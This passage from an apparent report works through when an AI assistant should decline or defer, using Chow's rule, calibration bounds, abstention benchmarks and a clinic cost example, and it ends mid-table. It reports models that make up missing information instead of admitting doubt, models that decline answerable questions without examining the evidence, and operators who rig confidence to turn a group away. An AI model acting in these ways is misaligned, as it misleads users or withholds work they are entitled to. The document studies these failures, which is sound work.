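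Language models explain themselves in fluent sentences, which may be more persuasive than a coloured X-ray. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested the effect of such explanations on 308 people who answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether its answer was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. The account of the flat segment contains no contradiction, so it would probably make a reader rely more on the answer.

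Wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors as well. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases along with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. Those doctors averaged 73%, against 85% for the others, even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. Both groups read written advice, so the trial can't show how much of the gap came from the wrong answers and how much from the arguments for them.

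None of these experiments compared a faithful and an unfaithful reason for the same wrong answer. That comparison would measure the harm an AI is meant to prevent by declining when it cannot give a faithful reason. Until someone makes it, the best estimate is that the wrong answer causes most of the harm and a persuasive written reason adds an unknown amount.

A false reason can also do harm after the case is over. In 2023, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute found that people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated diagnosis task kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes later experiments on whether warnings reduce this effect. A doctor who repeatedly reads that flat segments explain the assistant's answers might likewise start to give those segments too much weight in her own diagnoses.

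### What to measure locally

A clinic can't take these numbers as its own, because they come from other tasks, models and users. Nor can a clinic with ten doctors repeat an experiment that needed 259 clinicians to detect a rise of 11 points in missed treatments. It can get the first four figures below from past cases and ordinary records, and at least rough estimates of the others from a trial period:

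- how often the assistant is right in the cases it would decline, checked against later test results
- how often it declines, and how accurate its remaining answers are, for each age group, sex and other group that the clinic can identify
- how many of its non-answers are refusals and how many come from doubt
- how long a doctor takes over a declined case, and how long the patient waits for her
- how accurate the doctors are on those cases when they have no AI, when they see its answer, and when they learn that it has declined, with missed diagnoses and false alarms counted separately
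- how often doctors accept a wrong answer when it comes with the assistant's stated reason, with no reason, and with a tested finding such as "a younger man with this record would have got a no"
- what users do after the assistant declines, including how many look for advice elsewhere or give up
- how bad a missed diagnosis is for a patient compared with an unnecessary test or a week's delay, which the clinic has to judge with its doctors and patients

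## Setting a threshold for declining when the answer may be wrong

Once the clinic has rough figures for the harm of a wrong answer and of no answer, it can work out how doubtful an answer must be before declining is better. The usual methods use only the chance that the answer is wrong, not the stated reason.

### Chow's rule

The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, sets it out with three costs: nothing for a right answer, one unit for a wrong answer and a fixed amount for declining. In the clinic's own units, let a wrong answer cost L and declining cost d. An answer with a chance e of being wrong costs e × L on average, so declining is cheaper when:

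e × L > d, or e > d ÷ L

If a wrong answer is five times as bad as no answer, the assistant should decline whenever the chance of error is above 20%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same 20% threshold to point out that the exact probability often doesn't matter. If we know an answer is more than 80% likely to be right, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

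In medicine, a missed diagnosis and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Suppose we score the harm of missing a case of heart disease as 20, of a false alarm as 2 and of declining to answer as 1. If the chance of disease is p, the average harm is 20p for a "no" and 2(1 − p) for a "yes". The assistant should therefore say no when p is below 5%, say yes when it is above 50%, and decline in between. Because a "yes" is acceptable with a 40% chance of being wrong while a "no" is unacceptable even with a 6% chance, a clinic that required the same confidence for both answers would set the wrong threshold for at least one of them.

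*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) turns Chow's rule into a prompt for language models. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer that is exactly 90% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as declining. The paper recommends adding such instructions to established tests, so that the tests penalize models less for expressing doubt.

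All of this assumes the probabilities are correct. If the assistant puts the chance of error at 10% when it is really 30%, it will answer cases it should decline. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer.

### Risk-coverage curves

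A clinic can check how well a confidence score works by trying it on past cases. It needs both of the measures introduced earlier:

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers given ÷ cases answered

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why selective risk alone can mislead. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower selective risk, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

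To draw a risk-coverage curve, the clinic ranks its cases by confidence, then calculates the selective risk if the assistant had answered only the top case, only the top two, and so on. Here are ten invented patients:

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 96% | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 93% | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | wrong | 40% | 25% |
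| 5 | 86% | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 81% | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 74% | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 66% | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 58% | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 52% | wrong | 100% | 30% |

The curve plots the last column against coverage. If the clinic wants a selective risk of at most 15%, the assistant can answer for at most the top seven patients, so the clinic would set the threshold between 66% and 74%. If its cardiologist has time for only two patients in ten, the assistant has to answer for the other eight, and the clinic has to accept a risk of 25%. Raising the threshold doesn't always lower the risk. An assistant that answered only for the top four would be wrong more often than one that answered for the top seven, because the mistake on the fourth patient would be one in four answers instead of one in seven.

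The area under the curve summarizes the whole ranking as the average of the ten risks, which here is about 15%. The average would have been about 6% if the three wrong answers had been ranked last, and about 30% with the patients in random order.

A clinic can correct an overconfident assistant by rescaling its scores so that, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Chow's rule needs scores calibrated in this way. But Rabanser shows that rescaling can't fix a bad ranking if it keeps the cases in the same order. The wrong answer for the fourth patient would still rank above four right ones, and the curve would not change.

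### Passing the case to a fallible reviewer

Chow's rule gives declining a fixed cost, but when the assistant defers, a doctor takes over, and she makes mistakes too. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for this situation. The setting is software that reads invoices and bank statements and sends doubtful ones to staff, but the argument applies equally to a clinic. Let e be the assistant's chance of error, L the cost of an error, c the cost of a review and r the reviewer's error rate. The average costs are:

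answering: e × L

review: c + r × L

Review is cheaper when e × L > c + r × L. Dividing by L gives the rule:

defer when e > r + c ÷ L

Suppose an error causes a loss of 20, a review causes a loss of 1, and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time. The assistant should defer to the reviewer when its own chance of error is above 0.05 + 1 ÷ 20, or 10%. Deferring has an expected loss of 2. Answering has an expected loss of 1.6 when the assistant's chance of error is 8%, so it should answer, and 3 when that chance is 15%, so it should defer.

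The threshold would be 5% with a perfect reviewer, as in Chow's rule, and 25% with one who is wrong 20% of the time. With a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time, raising the cost of an error from 20 to 40 lowers the threshold only from 10% to 7.5%, and no error cost could bring it below 5%. High stakes justify a review only when the reviewer is less likely than the assistant to get the case wrong.

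The clinic should measure the reviewer's error rate on the cases it would send her, which tend to be harder. If she is wrong about 5% of all patients but 20% of the deferred ones, the threshold should be 25% rather than the 10% her overall error rate would suggest. She may also make the same errors as the assistant. If a patient's age sways them both, she will be least reliable on the patients whose answers most need checking. Lonkar acknowledges that the simple rule leaves out these shared errors, differences in skill between reviewers, and the time cases spend waiting.

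Limited staff time can rule out the threshold the formula gives. Lonkar looks for the cheapest threshold that keeps serious errors below a set rate and sends reviewers no more cases than they can handle. If no threshold does both, the system is not fit to work unsupervised, and nobody should loosen the limits after seeing the test results.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, calculate the most a review can cost for deferring to be worthwhile. They divide the average saving per case from fewer errors by the share of cases deferred. For example, if deferring 150 of 1,000 cases cuts the total cost of errors from 300 to 120, each review can cost up to 180 ÷ 150, or 1.2. This is the limit for a reviewer who is always right, so the real limit is lower.

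### Getting a guarantee from past cases

A threshold that worked on past cases may have worked by luck. In the table of ten patients, one of the top seven answers was wrong, but an assistant with a true error rate of 50% would do that well about 6% of the time. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a way to allow for luck. It uses a calibration set, a collection of cases with known answers that played no part in building the system:

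1. The clinic chooses the highest error rate it will accept among the answers given, how sure it wants to be, and a list of possible thresholds.
2. For each threshold, it counts the calibration cases that the assistant would have answered and how many of those answers were wrong.
3. It calculates an upper bound, a figure that the true error rate is very unlikely to exceed.
4. It adopts the threshold that answers the most cases while keeping the upper bound within the limit.

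Suppose the clinic has 1,000 past cases, accepts an error rate of 10% and wants to be 95% sure. With five thresholds to try, it has five chances to be fooled, so it divides the remaining 5% by five and calculates each bound with 99% confidence. The simplest formula is:

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1 ÷ 0.01) ÷ (2 × cases answered))

| Cases answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
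|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 108 | 12% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 49 | 7% | 12.7% |
| 500 | 15 | 3% | 9.8% |
| 300 | 6 | 2% | 10.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 16.2% |

Only the threshold at which the AI answers 500 cases passes. The stricter thresholds led to fewer mistakes, but on too few cases to provide strong evidence. A more exact formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, puts the limit for 700 cases just under 10%, so a clinic using it could let the AI answer 200 more. When no threshold passes, the procedure reports that the target is unattainable.

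Dong and Shinnou's proof requires the correction for trying several thresholds, but the pseudocode in their paper omits it and tries every score in the calibration set. Anyone who copied the pseudocode would not get the guarantee.

It takes many cases to show that an error rate is very low. Lonkar calculates that a system would have to handle about 2,995 independent cases without an error before we could be 95% sure that its error rate was below 0.1%. Several records from the same patient don't count as independent cases.

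The guarantee also depends on future cases resembling the calibration set. If the clinic calibrates on patients referred by family doctors and then starts to admit emergencies, the guarantee no longer holds. The same happens when the developer updates the model or the clinic rewrites the model's instructions. The clinic would then have no guarantee until it recalibrated on a new set of cases. Rabanser notes that confidence scores can also become unreliable when the data change, so the system may decline too often or answer cases it should have declined.

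Even when nothing has changed, an overall guarantee can hold while the assistant fails the patients who matter most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have heart disease and the assistant confidently says no to everyone. Its error rate is 5%, well within the limit, yet it has missed every sick patient. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal found a similar problem with conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. On 15 datasets in which one outcome was rarer than the other, sets built with an overall guarantee sometimes omitted the right answer for more than 99% of the rare cases. Calibrating separately for each outcome raised the share of rare cases whose set contained the right answer by an average of 61.7 percentage points. To do this, a clinic would need enough past patients who turned out to be ill.

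Overall performance figures can also hide abuse. Rabanser shows that an operator can deliberately lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while keeping its overall performance high. An insurer could use this to turn people away while appearing merely unsure about them.

### Learning to defer

The review rule uses a single error rate for the reviewer, but a cardiologist may be much more accurate with some patients than with others. Learning to defer instead estimates how likely the reviewer is to be right in each case.

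An error still counts as a loss of 20 and a review as a loss of 1. For one patient, the assistant has a 15% chance of error, but the tracing is of a rare kind that the cardiologist misreads 30% of the time. The expected loss is 3 if the assistant answers and 7 if it defers, so it should answer. For another patient, the assistant has an 8% chance of error and the cardiologist 1%. The expected loss is 1.6 if the assistant answers and 1.2 if it defers, so it should defer. A fixed threshold of 10% for the assistant's chance of error would lead to the wrong decision for both patients.

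*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes a simple method. Developers train one model to do the task and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then give each case to the task model or the expert, whichever is more likely to succeed. The paper objects that the task model never learns to make up for the expert's weaknesses. In its example, the expert does well on the larger of two groups. A task model trained separately is trained to do reasonably well on both, but it would be more useful if it focused on the smaller group and left the larger one to the expert. The paper therefore recommends training the model and the deferral rule together.

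*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the idea to several reviewers and sends each case to the one with the lowest expected loss. Methods that add a deferral rule after training, such as those in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), better suit a clinic that buys a finished assistant. The clinic would still need many cases with both the cardiologist's own judgement and the true diagnosis. With only a few hundred, it could probably estimate her error rate only for a few broad groups of patients.

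### Where a language model's confidence score comes from

These rules require an estimate of the chance of error. A language model doesn't supply one with its answer, so researchers derive it in several ways.

The confidence score that takes the least computation is based on the probability the model gave to each token in its answer. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports that the average log probability of these tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, even though one of the models had only a billion parameters. The ranking of the ten patients has a comparable AUROC of 0.76.

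The clinic can also estimate confidence by asking the same question several times and seeing how often the answers match. For longer answers, researchers group the responses by meaning and measure how widely they spread across the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy. This takes several times as much computing, and matching answers can still be wrong. An assistant that says yes to the man over 60 in 90% of runs may do so because it always gives too much weight to his age.

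The clinic can also ask the model how confident it is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which models' stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over well to new tasks, although extra training can improve it. A related method asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability it gives to "true". Developers with access to a model's hidden states can instead train a probe to recognise wrong answers.

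The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of threshold. Zhang and colleagues compared three of these scores, using each to withhold the same number of answers given by three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Averaged across three sets of factual questions, 59% of the answers withheld using token probabilities were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy.

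A model that isn't given a threshold may use one that doesn't suit its users. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B became more likely to decline than to answer only when its confidence fell below 38.6%. By Chow's rule, that would be right only if declining were about 61% as bad as making a mistake. When the instructions stated a threshold, confidence had too little influence on the decision. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. A clinic that tells its assistant to answer only when it is 90% sure therefore can't assume that the assistant will apply that threshold.

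### Whether language models decline the right questions

AbstentionBench tests a slightly different ability. A model should decline most of the benchmark's questions because they have no definite answer, not because it might get them wrong. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details and answers that nobody knows. They counted a response as declining if it expressed doubt or pointed out the problem.

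The study covered 20 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Larger models were hardly any better at declining than smaller ones. On MediQ, a medical dataset, models almost never declined when they should have. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse at declining on average, even in maths and science. These models often expressed doubt in their chain of thought but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing information. Instructions that described when to decline helped and caused few needless refusals.

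Later work found the same weakness in other reasoning models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that open models noticed missing information within about the first quarter of their chain of thought, at most, but kept reasoning. Rewarding models for stopping at that point improved their performance on unanswerable questions by 14.7% on average and shortened their reasoning by 44%. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test with robots, models declined 41.3% of instructions about an object that wasn't there but only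 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects. More reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 decline less often.

Some of the newest models have the opposite problem. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to decline. They then replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so declining became the only correct response. The last column below is calculated from their published figures.

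| Model | Declined, right answer available | Declined, right answer removed | Share of answers right, when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |

Removing the right answer made the eight models only five percentage points more likely to decline, on average. Wilcox and colleagues count every non-answer as a mistake on questions where the right answer is available. That seems too harsh, since a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to decline. On those questions, Astra gave a wrong answer about 3% of the time and Sol about 42%. Astra's caution would be the better policy if a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times as bad as no answer. But no expert checked the questions, so some of the answers counted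 as right may be wrong.

*EarthRecord* (2026) provides clearer evidence of needless declining. It asked models about landscape changes that they could investigate in satellite images. When the evidence was insufficient, ten models declined in at least 30 of 36 runs, which is much better than AbstentionBench would suggest. But GPT-6 Astra also declined 39% of the time on answerable questions that required it to recognise something, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of the 25 right every time. A medical assistant that behaved like this would decline the case of the man over 60 before reading his tracing. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix that, so the clinic should check what the assistant looked at before it declined.

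### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train a model to decline by itself. One method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and -1 for a wrong answer. Models trained this way make fewer mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues showed in October 2026 that most of their advantage over a good confidence threshold comes from better answers, not from better decisions about when to decline.

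They compared models trained to decline with untrained models at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. At equal coverage, a model can have a lower error rate only if it gets fewer questions wrong in the first place or withholds more of its wrong answers. Suppose an untrained model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. A threshold withholds 300 of its answers, 240 of them wrong, which leaves 160 errors in 700 answers, or 23%. A model trained to decline also withholds 300 answers, 240 of which would have been wrong, but the training has corrected 35 of the answers it gives. It makes 125 errors in 700 answers, or 18%, although it is no better at choosing what to withhold.

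The actual results were close to this. TruthRL's models would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions they declined, compared with 84.6% when the untrained models declined based on a semantic entropy threshold. The TruthRL models' remaining advantage came from better answers.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer accurately and used a probe afterwards to withhold doubtful answers. At the same coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other methods of training models to decline. The lead over TruthRL came from one reasoning model, and TruthRL was very slightly ahead on the other two models. All three models were small and answered short factual questions, so larger models might behave differently.

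Another advantage of a separate threshold is that the clinic can change it. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL's models with different rewards for declining, coverage usually moved by less than five points. A clinic that bought such a model would have to accept the model's level of caution, even if the consequences of wrong answers and of declining called for a different level there. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) may offer a solution. It trained a single model to adjust how often it declines according to a confidence target in the prompt. A clinic could then set the target to suit those consequences, but it would have to check on its own patients that, with a target of 90%, the model's answers were right at least 90% of the time.

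## Declining when the reason fails, with a worked example

A confidence threshold withholds answers that are likely to be wrong, regardless of the reasons given. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should also withhold a prediction when it can't offer a satisfactory explanation, even if the prediction is probably right. They call this learning to reject low-quality explanations. It is close to a policy of declining for lack of a faithful reason, but people can be satisfied with an unfaithful explanation. Such a policy can also do more harm than good unless false reasons are themselves harmful.

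### How the method works

The system has three parts. A predictor makes a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. An explainer scores how much each fact about the borrower pushed the prediction up or down. A rejector then rates the explanation. If the rating falls below a threshold, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation.

The explanations are lists of numerical scores. If the predictor rejects an applicant, for example, his income might have a large score against approval. A separate program, usually KernelSHAP, computes the scores by replacing facts in the record and measuring how the prediction changes. A language model's stated reason, by contrast, is text that the model itself generates.

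Developers train the rejector, called REX, as follows:

1. They run the predictor on a set of cases and compute an explanation for each.
2. They measure how faithful and how stable each explanation is. In a faithful explanation, changing the facts with high scores alters the prediction and changing the others doesn't. In a stable one, the scores stay similar when the explainer runs ten times.
3. People label each explanation good or bad, and can mark individual facts whose scores look wrong.
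4. The developers create extra examples by slightly altering scores that shouldn't affect the label, such as a score that people marked as wrong in an explanation they otherwise accepted.
5. They train a simple classifier to predict the label from the scores and the two measurements.
6. They set the threshold, either to match the number of cases that staff can take over or to match the share of bad explanations in the training data.

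### Five datasets and 1,050 shots at goal

Stradiotti and colleagues first tested REX on five datasets, covering breast cancer surgery, sleep, income, reoffending and photographs of celebrities. They had no human labels of explanation quality for these datasets, so they simulated the labels. An explanation counted as good if it was plausible and was not among the least faithful 10% or the least stable 10%. To judge plausibility, they listed facts that should or shouldn't matter and checked whether the explanation agreed with most of the list.

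REX separated good explanations from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.67 on breast cancer, 0.77 on sleep and between 0.90 and 0.99 on the other three datasets. The predictor's confidence scored 0.62 on breast cancer, 0.58 on income and 0.24 on sleep. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the more confident predictions usually had the worse explanations. A developer who noticed this could reverse the confidence score and get 0.76 on sleep, close to REX's 0.77.

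The high scores are less impressive than they look, because REX only had to rediscover a fixed rule. Its inputs included the measured faithfulness, the measured stability and the score of every fact, and the rule determined the labels from those alone.

The test with people was harder. Stradiotti and colleagues trained a model on 21,337 football shots to estimate the chance that a shot would score, using five facts such as the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position. They then had 175 people who watch and play football rate explanations for 1,050 shots from the Italian league. Each explanation got five ratings, and they counted it as bad if its average was below 3 out of 5. After they removed careless raters and explanations on which raters disagreed strongly, 718 explanations were left.

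On these, REX had an AUROC of 0.64, against 0.46 for the predictor's confidence. So confidence didn't help find explanations that people disliked, and REX helped only modestly. A score for how closely each shot resembled the training data did even worse, at 0.39, but reversing it would give 0.61, not far behind REX. Removing the disputed explanations probably made the task easier than it would be in a clinic, where the rejector would have to judge every case.

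Confidence may be more useful for finding unfaithful explanations than for finding unpopular ones. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured a different kind of uncertainty, which comes from having too little relevant training data. They estimated it from how much the many small models inside one predictor disagreed. Removing the facts that an explanation ranked highest changed the prediction a lot when the models agreed, as it should if those facts mattered, but changed it little when the models disagreed.

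Part of that difference may instead arise because a very confident prediction can lose more confidence when its main support is removed. Mikriukov and colleagues also used small models, mostly on data about wine, beans and rice. They propose withholding the explanation in uncertain cases while still giving the prediction. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) similarly proposes replacing the explanation with a statement that the model lacks training on such cases.

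### Good explanations and true ones

Participants in the football study rated how well each explanation matched the way they would explain the predicted chance of a goal themselves. Those ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. If the model had relied on something odd, participants would probably have given a lower rating to an explanation that reported it correctly.

The reoffending data show how this can go wrong. The list of facts that shouldn't matter included race and sex, and an explanation counted as plausible only if both scored zero. A truthful explanation that revealed the predictor's use of race was therefore labelled bad, while one that concealed it could pass unless it was among the least faithful tenth. There is a good case for blocking predictions that depend on race, but the fault then lies in the prediction, which the explanation correctly exposes. In the census example,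 a rejector trained this way would tend to accept an explanation that cited the woman's executive job and reject one that revealed the predictor's use of her race.

Plausibility also affected the labels more than faithfulness did. By definition, at most 20% of explanations could fail on faithfulness or stability, but 43% of the reoffending explanations and 60% of the sleep explanations counted as bad. More than half of the bad labels in each dataset therefore came from implausibility alone. Labeling a fixed 10% of explanations unfaithful is also arbitrary. That rule would fail a tenth of the explanations even if all of them were faithful, and would pass most of the unfaithful ones if half were unfaithful.

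A better measure of faithfulness wouldn't settle the matter entirely. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that each measure depends on a particular interpretation of what an explanation claims, and that developers have to justify that interpretation for the intended use. But a clinic that wants to know whether age influenced an answer has a fairly clear use. It could keep the design of REX and replace the labels with the results of changing patients' ages and asking the AI again.

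Having a language model choose between explanations is a poor substitute for such a test. *VERITYGATE* (2026), which checks a model's explanations against the data behind a recommendation, found that one leading model used as a judge chose the explanation shown first 83% of the time.

Quality scores can help people even when they don't measure faithfulness. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) scored the explanations that models gave for their answers to questions about pictures. The scores measured whether an explanation's details were in the picture and whether it ruled out other answers. People who couldn't see the picture were 11.1 percentage points more accurate at judging whether the model was right when they saw these scores. The scores are a check for factual errors, but a model could describe a picture perfectly without saying what led to its answer.

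The method would also need considerable changes before a clinic could use it with a language model. The predictors in the five datasets were simple linear models that used 12 to 39 facts per case, and the football model used five. REX needs a number for each fact, and an assistant's paragraph about a flat segment doesn't include one. Stradiotti and colleagues acknowledge that REX isn't designed to make predictions more accurate, and suggest combining it with a confidence threshold. They didn't measure whether people made better decisions with REX.

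### A thousand recommendations

The worked example shows when it is better for an assistant to decline than to give a recommendation it can't faithfully explain. The figures are invented, so a clinic would have to replace them with its own.

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations. It gives unfaithful reasons for 200 of them, and 10% of those recommendations (20) are wrong. It gives faithful reasons for the other 800, and 7.5% of those recommendations (60) are wrong. The total is 80 wrong recommendations.

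A detector flags 70% of the unfaithful reasons and 15% of the faithful ones. Assume that within each group it is no more likely to flag the reason for a wrong recommendation than the reason for a right one.

| | Recommendations | Flagged | Wrong among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful reason | 200 | 140 | 14 |
| Faithful reason | 800 | 120 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 23 |

A wrong recommendation costs 20. Deferring a case costs 2 in all, including the reviewer's time and the mistakes she makes. For the 260 flagged cases, the comparison is:

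answering: 23 × 20 = 460

deferring: 260 × 2 = 520

Deferring loses 60. The detector is reasonably good at finding unfaithful reasons but poor at finding wrong answers. If the clinic had picked 260 cases at random, about 21 would have been wrong, only two fewer than among the flagged cases.

The calculation so far puts no price on a false reason. Suppose each one does some separate harm, h, on top of any harm from a wrong answer. A patient might agree to an operation on a false basis, for example, or an engineer might repair the wrong part of the system. Answering the flagged cases then costs 460 + 140h, because 140 of them have unfaithful reasons. Deferring pays when:

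460 + 140h > 520, or h > 60 ÷ 140, which is about 0.43

That threshold is low because it treats 47 false reasons as equal in harm to one wrong recommendation. But the clinic must not count the same harm twice. If a false reason persuades a doctor to accept a wrong answer, the penalty of 20 already includes the result.

Now suppose the clinic ignores the reasons and defers the 100 cases in which the assistant is least confident. The assistant would get 30 of them wrong. Letting it answer all 100 would cost 600 and deferring them costs 200, so the clinic saves 400. It defers fewer than half as many cases as it did with the detector and avoids more mistakes.

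This assumes a good confidence score. With a worse one, such as the model's own stated confidence, the 100 cases would probably include fewer mistakes. But the clinic would still save something as long as they included more than 10 mistakes.

### Changing the assumptions

The last column of this table gives the separate harm that each false reason must do before it pays to defer the flagged cases.

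| Assumption | Cases flagged | Wrong among them | Cost of answering | Cost of deferring | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 260 | 23 | 460 | 520 | 0.43 |
| Perfect detector | 200 | 20 | 400 | 400 | any |
| Much weaker detector | 540 | 44 | 880 | 1,080 | 1.43 |
| Twice as many unfaithful reasons | 370 | 35 | 695 | 740 | 0.16 |
| Unfaithful reasons wrong 20% of the time, faithful 5% | 260 | 34 | 680 | 520 | none |
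| Unfaithful reasons wrong 5% of the time, faithful 8.75% | 260 | 17.5 | 350 | 520 | 1.21 |

Even with a perfect detector, the policy does no better than always answering. The detector flags exactly the 200 unfaithful reasons, and 10% of those recommendations are wrong, which is the error rate at which deferring and answering have the same expected loss (2 ÷ 20). At these error rates, the policy is worthwhile only if unfaithful reasons do some harm beyond that of wrong recommendations. With a perfect detector, any amount of such harm is enough.

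The original detector is about as good as current ones or better. If it gave only a yes or no, its two rates would give an AUROC of about 0.78, the same as the GPT-4o-mini judge had on expert-labelled reasoning. The much weaker detector in the table has an AUROC of 0.64, as REX did with football fans. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, it has to flag about half of the faithful reasons to catch 70% of the unfaithful ones, and most of the cases it hands over have faithful reasons.

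The share of unfaithful reasons may be higher than the one in five assumed in the example. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a test in which language models decided whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. When a model judged a patient ineligible, the researchers edited the record to remove the obstacles it had named. The decision changed in only 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the system. A clinician who checked a sample found that about a fifth of the edits weren't valid, so the share of unfaithful reasons may be smaller than these results suggest. Doubling the assumed share lowers the required harm to 0.16, because more of the detector's flags are correct.

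Strengthening the link between unfaithfulness and error changes the result most. If the unfaithful cases are wrong 20% of the time and the faithful ones 5%, the total is still 80 mistakes, but deferring the flagged cases now saves 160 even if false reasons do no separate harm. That is still less than the 400 saved by the confidence threshold. With the same total, deferring the flagged cases breaks even when the unfaithful cases are wrong about 12.7% of the time and the faithful ones 6.8%.

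Nobody can assume in advance that the link will be that strong. Expert labels suggested an even stronger link, while Redwood's hint tests suggested one in the opposite direction, as in the last row of the table. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports that the link between valid reasoning and correct predictions varied across the four models trained for the study, and recommends evaluating the two separately.

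### When a false reason is unlawful

Credit denials change the calculation more than any of these adjustments. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to deny a loan, so a false reason breaks the law even if the denial was justified. If each false notice costs the lender an estimated 12, including complaints and lawsuits, answering the 260 flagged cases costs 460 + 140 × 12 = 2,140. Deferring them costs 520, which saves 1,620.

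But the detector misses 60 unfaithful reasons. If the lender relies on the assistant for the other 740 denials, about 8% of those notices will be false. At the same price, the assistant should defer these cases too, because answering costs 57 × 20 + 60 × 12 = 1,860 and deferring costs 1,480. The law also doesn't allow a lender to send false notices to save money on reviews, so a detector with this miss rate can't make the assistant's denials lawful.

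### Using both thresholds

A clinic can apply a test of confidence and a test of reasons together, but the benefits don't simply add up. Suppose the detector flags 26% of the 100 least confident cases and 26% of the rest. The 1,000 recommendations might then divide like this:

| Group | Cases | Wrong | Unfaithful reasons | Cost of answering | Cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, flagged | 26 | 9 | 14 | 180 + 14h | 52 |
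| Low confidence, not flagged | 74 | 21 | 6 | 420 + 6h | 148 |
| High confidence, flagged | 234 | 14 | 126 | 280 + 126h | 468 |
| High confidence, not flagged | 666 | 36 | 54 | 720 + 54h | 1,332 |

The clinic should defer all the low-confidence cases, even if false reasons do no harm. It should defer the confident but flagged cases only if h is above 188 ÷ 126, or about 1.5. When the clinic used the detector alone, h only had to be above 0.43. The minimum is higher now because the confidence threshold has already removed many of the wrong answers that helped to justify deferring flagged cases.

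The total cost of each policy depends on how much separate harm a false reason does:

| Policy | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 12 |
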